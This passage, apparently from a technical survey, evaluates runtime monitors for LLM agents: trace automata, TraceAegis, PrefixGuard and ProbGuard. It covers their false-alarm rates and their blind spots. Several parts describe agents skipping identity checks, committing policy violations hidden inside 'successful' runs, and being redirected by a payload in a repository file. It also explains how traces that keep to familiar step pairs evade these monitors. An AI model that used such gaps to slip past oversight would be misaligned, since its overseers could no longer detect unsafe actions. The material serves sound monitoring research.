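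A bigger problem is that nobody knows p in advance. On SWE-agent, rare commands kept adding new states to the automaton for about the first 1,200 traces. If every transition occurred in at least 1% of runs, the chance of finding anything new after 693 runs would be less than 5%, so some transitions are almost certainly rarer. In a shop, rare transitions might include the steps for handling a recalled product or a deceased customer. A monitor should not treat these as violations merely because they are rare.

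### How well the automata fit

Replay fitness is the share of a trace's steps that the automaton can follow. For example, the rejected sequence user, search, edit, execute has a fitness of 3/4. Cho and colleagues built each automaton from 80% of a dataset and replayed the remaining 20%. The twelve datasets contain 184 to 8,337 runs each, from coding, web browsing, desktop and phone use, customer service and other areas. Average fitness on the held-out runs was at least 0.997 on every dataset.

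High fitness alone is easy to achieve, as the results for SWE-agent show:

| Method | States | Replay fitness |
|---|---|---|
| merging by last activity | 25 | 0.999 |
| Alergia | 35 | 0.999 |
| k-Tails, k = 1 | 75 | 0.996 |
| k-Tails, k = 2 | 333 | 0.971 |
| RPNI, stopped after 120 seconds | 59,510 | 0.646 |
| EDSM, a variant of RPNI | 1 | 1.000 |

EDSM merged everything into one state, which is useless as a monitor because it accepts any sequence of known activities. The web version of *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) gives the prefix tree's size before merging as 59,510, so RPNI had merged almost nothing when it ran out of time. The 2,380-fold size reduction that Cho and colleagues report relative to RPNI therefore compares their automaton with practically unmerged data. Alergia is a fairer comparison, and its automata had 1.0 to 6.0 times as many states as theirs, depending on the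 dataset.

A useful automaton must also reject traces. On the eight labeled datasets of real runs, the automata rejected every random sequence of activities and at least 99.9% of shuffled real runs. This shows that they capture more than a list of activities, but shuffling is a crude test because it usually breaks the basic order of a conversation, for instance by putting a tool's result before the call.

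Smaller changes are harder to detect. The automata for the three τ²-bench customer-service domains rejected only 61% to 80% of runs with a single step deleted. Deletions matter most for safety here, because an agent that skips an identity check produces this kind of trace.

The τ²-bench data come from GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One automaton built from all four models' runs had a fitness of 1.000 on each model. Cho and colleagues infer that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the order of steps more than the model does. However, the pooled automaton was likely to fit each model well because it includes transitions from all four. Building the automaton from one model's runs and replaying another's is a stronger test, and average fitness was then 0.962 in the airline domain, 0.972 in retail and 0.990 in telecom.

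These high values support the claim for these tasks. However, a monitor that raises an alarm at any unknown transition would still flag every run with a fitness below 1.000. A team that switches to a new model should therefore expect some false alarms until it has recorded that model's runs.

### Tool order varies less than arguments

Such an automaton is useful only if agents follow similar sequences of steps. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested this by giving six models from 2024 and 2025 the same 19 office tasks ten times each, which produced 1,140 traces. The ten simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any variation came from the models.

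Yagubyan compares the order of tools in two runs by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sequence and subtracting the result from 1. If one run searches the inbox, looks up a contact and creates an event, and another skips the contact lookup, the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Argument similarity is the share of name-value pairs that two runs have in common at the same step.

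Average similarity was 0.87 for tool order and 0.69 for arguments. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest similarity for tool order, at 0.71, while the other five models scored between 0.87 and 0.92. Vague requests such as "Get me ready for the investor call" lowered the averages to 0.79 for order and 0.52 for arguments. Arguments scored lower than order partly because the measure counts "Alice" and "alice" as different values, and because two runs that call different tools at the same step usually score zero for arguments as well.

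Consistency in the order of tool calls was also related to success. Model-task combinations with an order similarity of at least 0.90 completed 90.2% of runs correctly, compared with 61.2% for the rest. Consistency of arguments had no significant correlation with success, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is harmless. That may be true of search terms, but it doesn't extend to refund amounts or payment recipients. Most tasks took only one to four calls, and harder tasks may have caused both the inconsistency and the errors.

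Yagubyan suggests comparing the first two calls of each new run with a reference run, because 60% of the first differences between runs occurred there. The study did not test this as a monitor, so the false alarm rate is unknown. Two different openings may both be correct, especially for vague tasks.

### Predicting the next step and the outcome

The automaton can also store how often each transition occurred. Cho and colleagues estimate the probability of activity a in state q as

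P(a | q) = (C(q, a) + 1) / (C(q) + |A|)

Here C(q, a) is the number of times a followed q, C(q) is the number of transitions from q, and |A| is the number of activities. Adding 1 gives unseen transitions a nonzero probability. In the two coding runs above, there are four activities, and search was followed by edit twice and by execute twice. The probability of edit after search is therefore (2 + 1)/(4 + 4) = 3/8, and that of user after search is 1/8.

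The surprise of a step is −log₂ P(a | q), so rare steps have a high surprise. Here, edit after search has a surprise of 1.4 bits and user after search has 3 bits. On five datasets, the average surprise was 0.93 bits when the model took the state into account and 2.44 bits when it used only the overall frequency of each activity. This is roughly the difference between choosing among two equally likely options and choosing among five.

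The improvement is large, but it does not require an automaton. Since the state is just the last activity, the prediction is the same as that of a bigram model, a table of how often each activity follows each other one. The two agreed to within 0.0009 bits on all twelve datasets. Longer context helps further. A logistic regression that also used the previous seven steps reduced the average surprise to 0.73 bits. (ProbGuard, a separate monitor, uses transition probabilities to predict safety violations.)

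Predicting failure requires more than checking whether a run fits the automaton. Replay fitness alone had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance, because failed and successful runs follow the same transitions. Cho and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on labeled runs, using features such as the number of visits to each state, the length of messages there, the error rate and the surprise of the steps. On held-out runs, it reached these values:

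| Dataset | Task | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench telecom | customer service | 0.941 |
| WebArena | web browsing | 0.903 |
| ATBench | distinguishing safe from unsafe runs | 0.894 |
| AgentNet | desktop use | 0.890 |
| τ²-bench airline | customer service | 0.864 |
| SWE-agent | coding | 0.799 |
| τ²-bench retail | customer service | 0.779 |
| OSWorld | desktop use | 0.774 |
| SWE-smith | coding, synthetic | 0.703 |

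ATBench is the only one of these datasets with safety labels, and the result there is good, but the order of steps probably contributes little to it. A simpler classifier that used only the frequency of each activity reached 0.553 on ATBench. Adding information about how transitions differ between safe and unsafe runs to a similar baseline gave 0.703. The rest of the gain came with a stronger classifier and additional features, including message lengths and error rates, which come from the messages.

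Results on SWE-agent are similar. A classifier using features from the automaton's states had an AUROC of 0.813, while the same type of classifier using ordinary statistics of the activity sequence had 0.793. Even this small gap may not be due to the automaton, because only the automaton's features included information about message content.

### The SWE-agent monitor

All these AUROC values are for complete runs. To catch failures earlier, Cho and colleagues tested a monitor that follows the automaton step by step. Its main signal combines the cycle rate, which measures how much a run loops through the same states, with a minimum number of distinct states. On SWE-agent, it fired after 32% of the run on average, with a precision of 85.9%, a recall of 95.5% and an F1 of 0.904.

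These figures look excellent until one considers that 84.3% of the runs in the dataset fail. Flagging every run gives an F1 of 0.914, which is higher than the monitor's. The published precision and recall imply the following counts for 1,000 runs:

| | Monitor fires | Monitor stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 805 | 38 | 843 |
| Successful runs | 132 | 25 | 157 |

The monitor thus flags about 84% of the successful runs. Using it to stop runs early would save a lot of computation but would also abort most of the runs that were going to succeed. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the high failure rate dominates F1, and they also report AUROC, which was 0.66 at the 25% point of the run. This early signal is weak, partly because the strongest single predictor, whether the agent reaches the submission step, becomes visible only late in a run.

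A much stricter threshold on the cycle rate gave no false alarms, but it caught only 11.3% of failures. If the overall failure rate applies to the test set, about 63 of its 400 runs were successful, so the true false alarm rate could still be almost 5%, by the same calculation as for clean runs. On two other datasets, τ²-bench retail and SWE-smith, the monitor was no more precise than flagging every run.

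### What pairs of steps leave out

An automaton that remembers only the last activity cannot enforce the shop's identity rule. Suppose that the shop's recorded runs follow two routes, each of them many times and each of them safe:

- verify_identity, get_order, issue_refund
- get_order, verify_identity, issue_refund

The second route starts with get_order, and in the first route issue_refund follows get_order. The automaton therefore accepts get_order, issue_refund, in which the agent issues a refund without any identity check. No recorded run did this, and a monitor would catch it with a single bit that records whether identity has been verified. Cho and colleagues likewise warn that an adversarial trace can pass if it keeps to the usual pairs of activities.

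Remembering the last two activities instead of one would catch this example, but would fail once two harmless steps separated the verification from the refund. Each additional remembered step can also multiply the number of states by the number of activities.

Alergia can solve this case in another way. After verify_identity and get_order, the next step is always a refund, whereas after get_order alone it is always a verification. With enough runs, Alergia detects this difference and keeps two states for get_order, only one of which leads to a refund. Cho and colleagues treat Alergia's additional states as a disadvantage, and in their tests the features from its automata predicted failure less well on eight of nine datasets, but the monitor needs the additional state to check the identity rule.

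*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) applies Alergia to a security-testing agent for this reason. A language model first proposes categories for the agent's actions and their results, then merges categories with similar meanings and labels each step with an action category and a result category. Each pair of labels is a symbol, so a successful identity check and a failed one could become different symbols. Alergia then infers states from differences in what happens later. If the agent habitually skipped a check, Alergia, like Daikon, would treat skipping it as normal.

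If the event mapping keeps only the tool's name, neither automaton can distinguish a 60-dollar refund from a 6,000-dollar one. GK-Tails, an extension of k-Tails, adds conditions on values by running Daikon on the data for each transition. The transition to issue_refund could then require that the refund not exceed the order total.

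## TraceAegis and PrefixGuard: learning from normal and failed runs

Cho and colleagues built their automata from successful and failed runs together, so a run's fit to the automaton could not predict its outcome. The monitor TraceAegis instead learns only from normal runs and flags departures from them. PrefixGuard, a monitor from May 2026, learns from runs labeled as successes or failures and estimates during a new run whether it is about to fail.

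### How TraceAegis profiles normal runs

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) monitors an agent by reading the log of a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools that records the input, output and order of the calls. It needs no access to the agent's prompts or reasoning.

One of their test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It fetches a list of symptom keywords (A1), asks which departments match the patient's symptoms (A2) and then gets a checklist from each department. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs orthopedics and psychiatry, and the agent may call these two in either order. To avoid storing every possible order, TraceAegis assigns each tool a level:

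1. Each tool starts at its earliest position in any normal run.
2. TraceAegis moves a tool up if it is more than one level below the tool called just before it, or if it is below a tool called later in the same run.
3. Whenever a tool moves up, TraceAegis rechecks every run that contains it, until nothing changes.

This puts A1 on level 1, A2 on level 2 and both departments on level 3. TraceAegis treats tools on the same level as interchangeable. It then splits the run into two units, "A1, A2, orthopedics" and "A1, A2, psychiatry". It gets the same two units whichever department came first.

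Next, a language model writes a rule for each unit, with one set of conditions per tool call. It then merges the rules for units that use the same tools. For example, "knee pain leads to orthopedics" and "arm pain leads to orthopedics" become one rule that accepts either symptom. The model also drops conditions that appear in only a few cases.

TraceAegis checks a new run in two stages. First, a structural check flags the run if it returns to a higher level or contains a unit missing from the profile. If the run passes, a language model compares its conditions with those in the rules. Each tool call must have at least one condition similar in meaning to one in the rule. For example, if the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the order of calls is normal but the conditions don't match.

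A technology company's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, tested TraceAegis under more realistic conditions. The target was an agent that searches software for vulnerabilities in five stages: collecting context, preprocessing, analyzing code, verifying the findings at runtime and writing a report. The team hid a payload in a configuration file in a public repository. After fetching the file, the agent wrote its report before verifying its findings. Neither call was suspicious by itself, but TraceAegis flagged the reversed order. It caught 132 of 140 manipulated sequences, though Liu and colleagues report no false alarm rate for this test.

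The structural check is weaker when steps can happen in either order. In the shop's two safe routes, the agent verifies the customer either before or after looking up the order. The algorithm would put both steps on level 1 and the refund on level 2, which gives the units "verify, refund" and "look up, refund". If the agent looks up the order and issues the refund without verifying the customer, the run matches the second unit and passes, just as it passed the last-activity automaton. TraceAegis would flag it only if the agent had always verified the customer first in the normal runs.

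One bad run in the profile can have the same effect. If the report came before the verification in just one recorded run, both would end up on the same level. Adding normal runs could not undo this, because tools only move up.

### TraceAegis against language models alone

For their main test, Liu and colleagues used the hospital agent and a purchasing agent, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs each. Half of the abnormal runs have an unfamiliar order of calls, and the other half have a familiar order but wrong content. The baselines are language models that judge the runs without TraceAegis. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that the test set had 300 normal runs per agent, with the following false alarm rates:

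| Agent | Language model | Detection, model alone | Detection, TraceAegis | False alarms, model alone | False alarms, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | GPT-OSS-120B | 77.7% | 97.0% | 2.0% | 7.7% |
| Hospital | DeepSeek-V3 | 77.7% | 96.3% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Purchasing | GPT-OSS-120B | 49.0% | 93.3% | 2.3% | 6.0% |
| Purchasing | DeepSeek-V3 | 75.7% | 93.3% | 4.0% | 7.0% |

TraceAegis improved detection considerably, but in three of the four cases it also raised more false alarms. Its false alarm rate depended heavily on the language model, ranging from 1% to 36% across both agents and all five models tested. The structural check depended less on the model. On the purchasing agent, TraceAegis caught all 150 runs with steps in an unfamiliar order whichever model it used, but it caught between 64 and 130 of the 150 runs with wrong content, depending on the model.

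The hierarchy also helps the language model write better rules. With GPT-OSS-120B, removing the hierarchy lowered F1 on the hospital agent from 0.948 to 0.499. In one example without it, the model merged visits to gynecology, gastroenterology and oncology into a single confused rule. But Liu and colleagues did not compare TraceAegis with a simpler sequence model, such as an automaton, so it is unclear how much of the detection requires this particular hierarchy.

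TraceAegis describes its tool as a way to analyze runs after they end, and it reports no lead time (how long before the end of a run an alarm comes). PrefixGuard is meant to give warnings before a run ends.

### From raw steps to a risk score

PrefixGuard first rewrites each step of a trace as a record with separate fields for the action, the tool and its arguments, the status, the result and other observations. It then gives each word in the record a numerical weight, which is high if the word is common in this step but rare elsewhere. A trained layer turns these weights into probabilities over a fixed number of event types. PrefixGuard learns the types during training so that they help predict failure. An additional term in the training objective favors assigning each step clearly to one type and using many types overall.

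A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a neural network that updates an internal memory at each step, reads the events and outputs a risk between 0 and 1. To train it, PrefixGuard labels every prefix, the part of a run up to some step t. For a run of T steps and a warning horizon of H steps:

label(t) = 1 if the run fails and T − t ≤ H, otherwise 0

In a failed run of 20 steps with H = 3, the label is 1 for steps 17 to 20 and 0 for all earlier ones, even if the decisive mistake happened at step 5. With an unlimited horizon, all 20 steps get the label 1, including those before the mistake.

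Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, try to label the mistake itself. A language model identifies the first critical error that the agent never corrects, and only the steps from there on count as failing. On 150 runs, 80% of the model's choices were within one step of the human labels. These labels are closer to what a monitor should detect, but they add the language model's errors to the training data.

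### Setting the alarm threshold

PrefixGuard sets its threshold on separate calibration runs. It takes the highest risk score of each of the n successful ones and sorts these peaks from lowest to highest. For a false alarm budget α, the threshold is just above the peak at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, has 136 successful calibration runs. With α = 10%, k is 124, so at most 12 of these runs would cause a false alarm. If future successful runs come from the same distribution, the expected false alarm rate is at most 10%. This is an average over possible calibration sets, and any particular set may give a higher rate.

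The developers tested PrefixGuard on 62,227 runs from four benchmarks: WebArena, τ²-bench, SkillsBench (mainly coding) and TerminalBench (command-line work). The table shows test results with a 10% budget, averaged over three training runs. False alarms are the share of successful runs with an alarm before the final step. Lead is the average share of a failed run that remains at the first alarm, counting missed runs as zero.

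| Benchmark | Horizon | Failed runs caught | False alarms | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 3 steps | 51.4% | 7.4% | 3.5% |
| WebArena | unlimited | 65.7% | 9.1% | 40.1% |
| τ²-bench | 3 steps | 99.7% | 12.3% | 16.5% |
| τ²-bench | unlimited | 87.8% | 10.8% | 55.3% |
| SkillsBench | 3 steps | 74.1% | 9.0% | 5.9% |
| SkillsBench | unlimited | 69.6% | 10.1% | 56.0% |
| TerminalBench | 3 steps | 96.4% | 9.5% | 22.4% |
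| TerminalBench | unlimited | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.3% |

With the three-step horizon, PrefixGuard catches nearly every failure on τ²-bench, but the average run there has only about 15 steps, so the alarm typically leaves two or three steps before the run ends. The false alarm rate on τ²-bench exceeded 10% in every training run and at every horizon.

### Do failed runs help?

Three of the baselines (DeepLog, LogBERT and a method based on principal component analysis (PCA)) learn only from successful runs, as TraceAegis learns only from normal ones. A fourth, PPM-LSTM, also learns from failures but uses only tool names and status codes. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also judged 200 prefixes per benchmark without training.

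The developers compared these methods by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision over all levels of recall. For random guessing, it is roughly the share of positive prefixes. The values for a three-step horizon are:

| Benchmark | Random | PrefixGuard | PPM-LSTM | PCA | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| τ²-bench | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
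| SkillsBench | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| TerminalBench | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

PrefixGuard had the highest AUPRC of the trained methods on every benchmark and at every horizon. The comparison favors models trained on failures because the test was to predict failure. PCA still caught every failed run on τ²-bench, SkillsBench and TerminalBench at the same false alarm budget, though with an average lead of only 4% to 8%. Apparently, a model trained only on successful runs can recognize the end of a failed run, while training on failed runs helps PrefixGuard warn earlier.

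The order of events seems to matter less. A simpler network that averages the features of all steps so far, ignoring their order, did at least as well as the GRU in 15 of 24 settings, including all six on τ²-bench. Cho and colleagues similarly found that much of the information about failure came from the content of the messages.

### Tracing a warning to its steps

A risk score doesn't show what went wrong. PrefixGuard therefore also builds a finite automaton from the most probable event at each step. As in Alergia, it starts with a prefix tree and merges statistically similar nodes, but it compares the nodes' failure rates. Two nodes u and v, with n training visits each and failure rates r, may merge if

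|r(u) − r(v)| ≤ 1.36 × (1/√n(u) + 1/√n(v))

and their successors also pass this test. With rates of 20% and 45% and 100 visits to each node, the limit is 27 percentage points, so they can merge. With 400 visits each, it is 14 points and they stay separate.

The automata are small, averaging 10 to 24 states at the three-step horizon, and each state has a risk estimated from the calibration runs. A reviewer can follow a run through the states and see where it got stuck. In one τ²-bench run, an agent was trying to fix a customer's picture messaging. Changing the network mode improved the connection, but the messaging checks still failed, and the path ended up looping in one state. The loop marked the unproductive part of the run, but only the backend records showed that the checks were failing because roaming was still off.

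The team also had AI agents review 500 failed runs. In 113 of these, the agent had fixed one problem but left another necessary condition unmet. In 70 of those 113, the path through the automaton did not distinguish the two conditions, so a reviewer would have to read the log.

The automaton can sometimes replace the GRU. On τ²-bench with a three-step horizon, it caught 99.6% of failures with 8.7% false alarms. On WebArena, however, it never raised an alarm. Its riskiest state occurred in at least 15 of the 136 successful calibration runs, but the false-alarm budget allowed alarms on only 12, so no threshold could flag that state and stay within the budget.

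### Hard tasks and failing runs

Task difficulty may partly explain the long lead times with an unlimited horizon. Every task in PrefixGuard's test sets also occurs in its training data, and TerminalBench's 34,397 runs cover only 89 tasks. A model could learn to recognize tasks that usually fail and raise an alarm early, whatever the agent does.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks that an agent tried ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. If each run's risk score is its task's failure rate (0.1 or 0.9), the AUROC over all 20 runs is 0.90. Within each task it is 0.50, because all ten runs have the same score.

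On τ²-bench, they scored each run by the failure rate of the same model's other attempts at the task. This reached a median AUROC of 0.855 without using any information from the run itself. When they compared only runs of the same task by the same model, early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55. In simulations with a fixed computing budget, stopping runs early became worthwhile only at scores of about 0.84 to 0.93.

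Other evidence suggests that runs of the same task can differ more clearly. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained a separate classifier for each task and predicted the outcomes of new runs with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Their more general model also worked on unfamiliar tasks and gave confident predictions long before the end of a run. On long research tasks, however, *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that confidence at the last step was much more informative than confidence earlier in the run. PrefixGuard's AUPRC combines all tasks, so it cannot show how much of the early warning concerns the particular run rather than the task. A team that wants to stop runs early should first test the monitor on repeated attempts at the same task.

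### Unusual, unsuccessful and unsafe

Suppose that in all the shop's recorded normal runs, the agent verifies the customer, looks up the order and then issues the refund. In a new run, a customer reports broken headphones. The agent looks up the order and refunds the correct 60 dollars without verifying her identity. She is the real customer, and the case ends successfully.

TraceAegis would flag this run because "look up, refund" is not in its profile. PrefixGuard would probably not flag it, since runs like this one end well and are labeled "success". The flag is justified because the next person to ask for a refund might be an impostor. But TraceAegis would also flag a run in which the agent verified the customer and then used a new tool to check for a product recall, although the extra step is harmless.

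In at least one benchmark, successful runs often contain violations. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined three models on τ-bench and found that 27% to 78% of the successes concealed violations. Its definition of a violation is broad, including unanswered questions and false statements about company policy. GPT-5, one of the three models tested, judged the runs. The PrefixGuard paper used a narrower test with five rules for the retail domain, such as sending refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Of 265 successful runs, 21 broke at least one rule. Some of these violations were harmless. In one run, the agent correctly exchanged a pair of boots and then attempted a return that the order's new status no longer allowed, and the tool rejected it.

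Failure and unsafe conduct partly overlap. *NOMOS* (2026) notes that on τ²-bench, forbidden cancellations and modifications corrupt the final database, so the benchmark already counts them as failures. A failure model can learn to predict these. But if an attacker gets the agent to leak a customer's address while it completes the requested task, a label based on the final database would still be "success".

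Written rules can fill some of this gap and can run alongside PrefixGuard's automaton, but PrefixGuard's learned events are a poor basis for such rules. On τ²-bench, PrefixGuard assigned the same event to restarting a phone and to checking whether it could send picture messages. The developers had labeled that event as a change to the phone, so a rule against two changes without a read-only step between them flagged a run when the agent only performed the check. The developers based the five retail rules on the actual tool calls and replies instead.

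Another option is to train on examples of bad conduct. *TrajAD* (2026) combines normal runs with anomalous ones and stops the agent before its next step when it detects an anomaly. This requires someone to collect or create the bad examples, and new kinds of attack may not resemble them. (ProbGuard instead predicts whether a run will violate a stated rule.)

TraceAegis doesn't need such examples, but like Daikon it treats recorded behavior as correct, so someone has to make sure the normal runs it learns from are safe. Liu and colleagues generated these runs from valid requests and expected tool responses. Selecting the shop's successful runs would not be enough to ensure this.

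## ProbGuard: predicting violations with a Markov chain

PrefixGuard estimates whether a run will fail, but a run can succeed and still be unsafe. For example, a household robot might serve dinner and leave the stove burning. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) estimates the probability that an agent will break a stated safety rule, and intervenes when that probability gets too high. The paper first appeared in August 2025 under the name Pro2Guard and was later revised for ASE 2026, a software engineering conference.

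In ProbGuard's running example, a user asks a robot to cook dinner and then, while the water is heating, to fetch a package from the porch. The safety rule is that the robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. An ordinary monitor would report a violation only after the ten minutes had passed, when the pot may already have boiled dry. ProbGuard tries to warn the robot early enough for it to get back in time.

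### From a kitchen to eight states

A kitchen can be in unboundedly many states, because the robot's position, the water's temperature and the time all vary. ProbGuard makes this finite with predicate abstraction. An expert chooses predicates φ₁ to φₙ, which are conditions that are either true or false, and ProbGuard replaces each concrete state v with a vector of truth values:

s(v) = (φ₁(v), φ₂(v), …, φₙ(v))

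The stove rule needs three predicates: the stove is on, the robot is in the kitchen, and the robot has been away for at least ten minutes. Three predicates give at most 2³ = 8 states, however long the run lasts. The expert also removes impossible combinations, such as the robot being both in the kitchen and away for at least ten minutes.

Predicates can also describe the past, so the bit that records whether the shop's agent has verified a customer could be one. But the abstraction loses any detail the predicates leave out, such as the exact amount of a refund. (Some other tools pass the actual arguments to a logic solver.) Adding predicates preserves more detail, but each one can double the number of states.

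### Counting transitions

ProbGuard converts recorded runs into sequences of these states and counts how often one state follows another. From these counts it builds a discrete-time Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. In Wang and Wei's example, 31 of the 184 transitions from "stove off, in kitchen" lead to "stove on, in kitchen", so the estimated probability of that transition is 16.85%.

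If the robot never stayed away too long in the recorded runs, plain frequencies would put the probability of this violation at zero. Like Cho and colleagues, Wang and Wei avoid this by adding a small number α to the counts, which is called Laplace smoothing. Adding it to every count, however, would also give impossible transitions a positive probability, such as a car reaching its destination after a crash. The expert therefore specifies which transitions are possible, and ProbGuard smooths only those:

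P(sⱼ | sᵢ) = (nᵢⱼ + α) / (nᵢ + kᵢα) if the transition is possible, otherwise 0

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded transitions from sᵢ to sⱼ, nᵢ is the total number from sᵢ, and kᵢ is the number of possible next states. Wang and Wei set α to 1. Suppose the robot left the kitchen ten times with the stove on and always came back in time. If the only possible next states are "back in the kitchen" and "away too long", the estimated probability of staying away too long is (0 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 8%. After one safe absence, it would be 1/3. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the smoothing in rarely visited states.

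### When the monitor intervenes

At every step, ProbGuard finds the current state and calculates the probability that the run will never reach an unsafe state from there. It intervenes if this probability is below a threshold θ, so a higher θ makes the monitor stricter. Consider this invented chain for the stove:

| Current state | Next state | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| stove on, in kitchen | finished safely | 0.6 |
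| stove on, in kitchen | stove on, in kitchen | 0.3 |
| stove on, in kitchen | stove on, away | 0.1 |
| stove on, away | stove on, in kitchen | 0.5 |
| stove on, away | unsafe | 0.5 |

Let x be the probability of staying safe from "stove on, in kitchen" and y the probability from "stove on, away". Each is the average of the values for the possible next states, with 1 for a safe finish and 0 for the unsafe state:

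x = 0.6 + 0.3x + 0.1y

y = 0.5x

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 0.65x = 0.6, so x = 0.92 and y = 0.46.

With θ = 0.7, the monitor intervenes as soon as the robot leaves the kitchen. This catches every unsafe run, because the robot has to leave before it can stay away too long. It also causes a false alarm in one of every 14 safe runs, when the robot leaves but comes back in time. With θ = 0.95, the monitor intervenes as soon as the stove is on, so every safe run has a false alarm.

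Wang and Wei write the safety rule as AG ¬unsafe, which means that the state is never unsafe on any path. The formula is in computation tree logic, a temporal logic for statements about branching futures. The program PRISM then calculates the probability. Since the chain doesn't change during a run, ProbGuard can calculate the values for all states in advance and look them up. With up to 32 states, this adds less than 50 milliseconds per decision.

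ProbGuard can respond to a low probability by halting the agent or re-prompting it. Re-prompting adds a warning to the agent's instructions. The warning includes the safety rule, the current state and the risky transition with its probability. The agent can still ignore the warning.

### Deadlines as countdowns

Some rules require a response within a certain number of steps. For example, *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a collection of simulated household tasks, requires a robot to turn off a stove burner within two steps of turning it on. The predicate "burner on" is not enough to check this rule, because it doesn't show how long the burner has been on.

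ProbGuard therefore runs a small automaton alongside the chain. The automaton is idle until the trigger occurs, then counts down the remaining steps. It returns to idle if the agent responds in time and otherwise enters a "violated" state, which it never leaves. For the burner rule, a bad run looks like this:

| Step | Action | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | turn the burner on | 2 steps left |
| 1 | put a potato in the pan | 1 step left |
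| 2 | fill a cup with water | violated |

ProbGuard combines each state of the chain with each state of the countdown. The question of whether the agent will respond in time then becomes whether the combined chain will reach a "violated" state, which it can answer with equations like those for the stove. (The automaton in the paper actually allows one step too many, because it enters "violated" only if there is still no response at step 3. Starting the countdown one lower would fix this.)

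The countdown makes the model larger, since a limit of 100 steps requires up to 103 countdown states for every state of the chain. In Wang and Wei's driving tests, each step lasts 100 milliseconds, so 100 steps take 10 seconds. An LLM agent's steps have no fixed length, so a countdown of steps cannot check the ten-minute stove rule.

### Results on household tasks

SafeAgentBench has 750 tasks: 450 hazardous ones and 300 safe ones for comparison. The hazardous tasks include 300 detailed instructions, such as breaking a vase, and 100 that are more abstract, such as causing harm to property. The other 50 are longer tasks with a hidden hazard, such as cooking a potato and then watering a plant without leaving the burner on. Yin and colleagues judge the results by checking the state of the simulated room or by asking GPT-4 whether the agent's plan would complete the task. They need GPT-4 because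 the simulator can't represent some results, such as a wet surface.

Agents rarely refused the hazardous tasks. Of nine agent designs running on GPT-4, the most cautious refused only 10% of the detailed hazardous instructions. Yin and colleagues also had GPT-4 check each planned step before execution, but this did not make the agents much safer without making them worse at planning.

Wang and Wei tested ProbGuard on tasks from this benchmark with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. For each task, they learned a chain from 30 runs.

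| Intervention | θ | Unsafe | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| re-prompting | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| halting | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| halting | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| halting | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| halting | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |

Re-prompting reduced the unsafe rate by about two thirds, and the agent still completed 80% as many tasks as it did without a monitor. Halting the agent at the same threshold prevented nearly all unsafe behavior but also most of the useful work.

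The halting results also indicate roughly how accurate the predictions are. Without a monitor, the unsafe and completion rates add up to 100%, so each run apparently counted as one or the other. Since halting only cuts runs short, the drop in each rate shows roughly how many runs of that kind the monitor stopped. With θ = 0.5, it stopped about 47% of the runs that would have been unsafe and 31% of those that would have completed the task. With θ = 0.9, the figures were 94% and 82%. The four thresholds imply an AUROC of about 0.63, only modestly better than guessing.

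Re-prompting works better because an unnecessary warning does less damage than an unnecessary halt. Re-prompting at θ = 0.9 and halting at θ = 0.3 led to similar completion rates, but the unsafe rate was 14% with re-prompting and 29% with halting. However, Wang and Wei did not test a fixed safety reminder at every step, so it is unclear how much of this improvement is due to the predictions. Their comparison with the rule-based monitor AgentSpec gives only a 12% reduction in token use and no difference in safety.

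The chain also describes how the agent behaves without a monitor, because Wang and Wei recorded the training runs before deployment. Once a warning changes what the agent does, the old transition probabilities may no longer apply.

### Results on driving

The second test uses Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written control logic. Apollo is not an LLM, but ProbGuard can still monitor it because ProbGuard needs only a sequence of states. The table shows how many seconds before a violation ProbGuard raised an alarm, on average, in seven traffic scenarios. The last row shows how often it raised an alarm on safe runs.

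| Rule | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop at a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| stop at a red light, scenario A | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| stop at a red light, scenario B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| stop at a red light, scenario C | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| avoid collisions, left turn | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| avoid collisions, another scenario | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
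| yield in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| False alarms | 0% | 75% | 100% |

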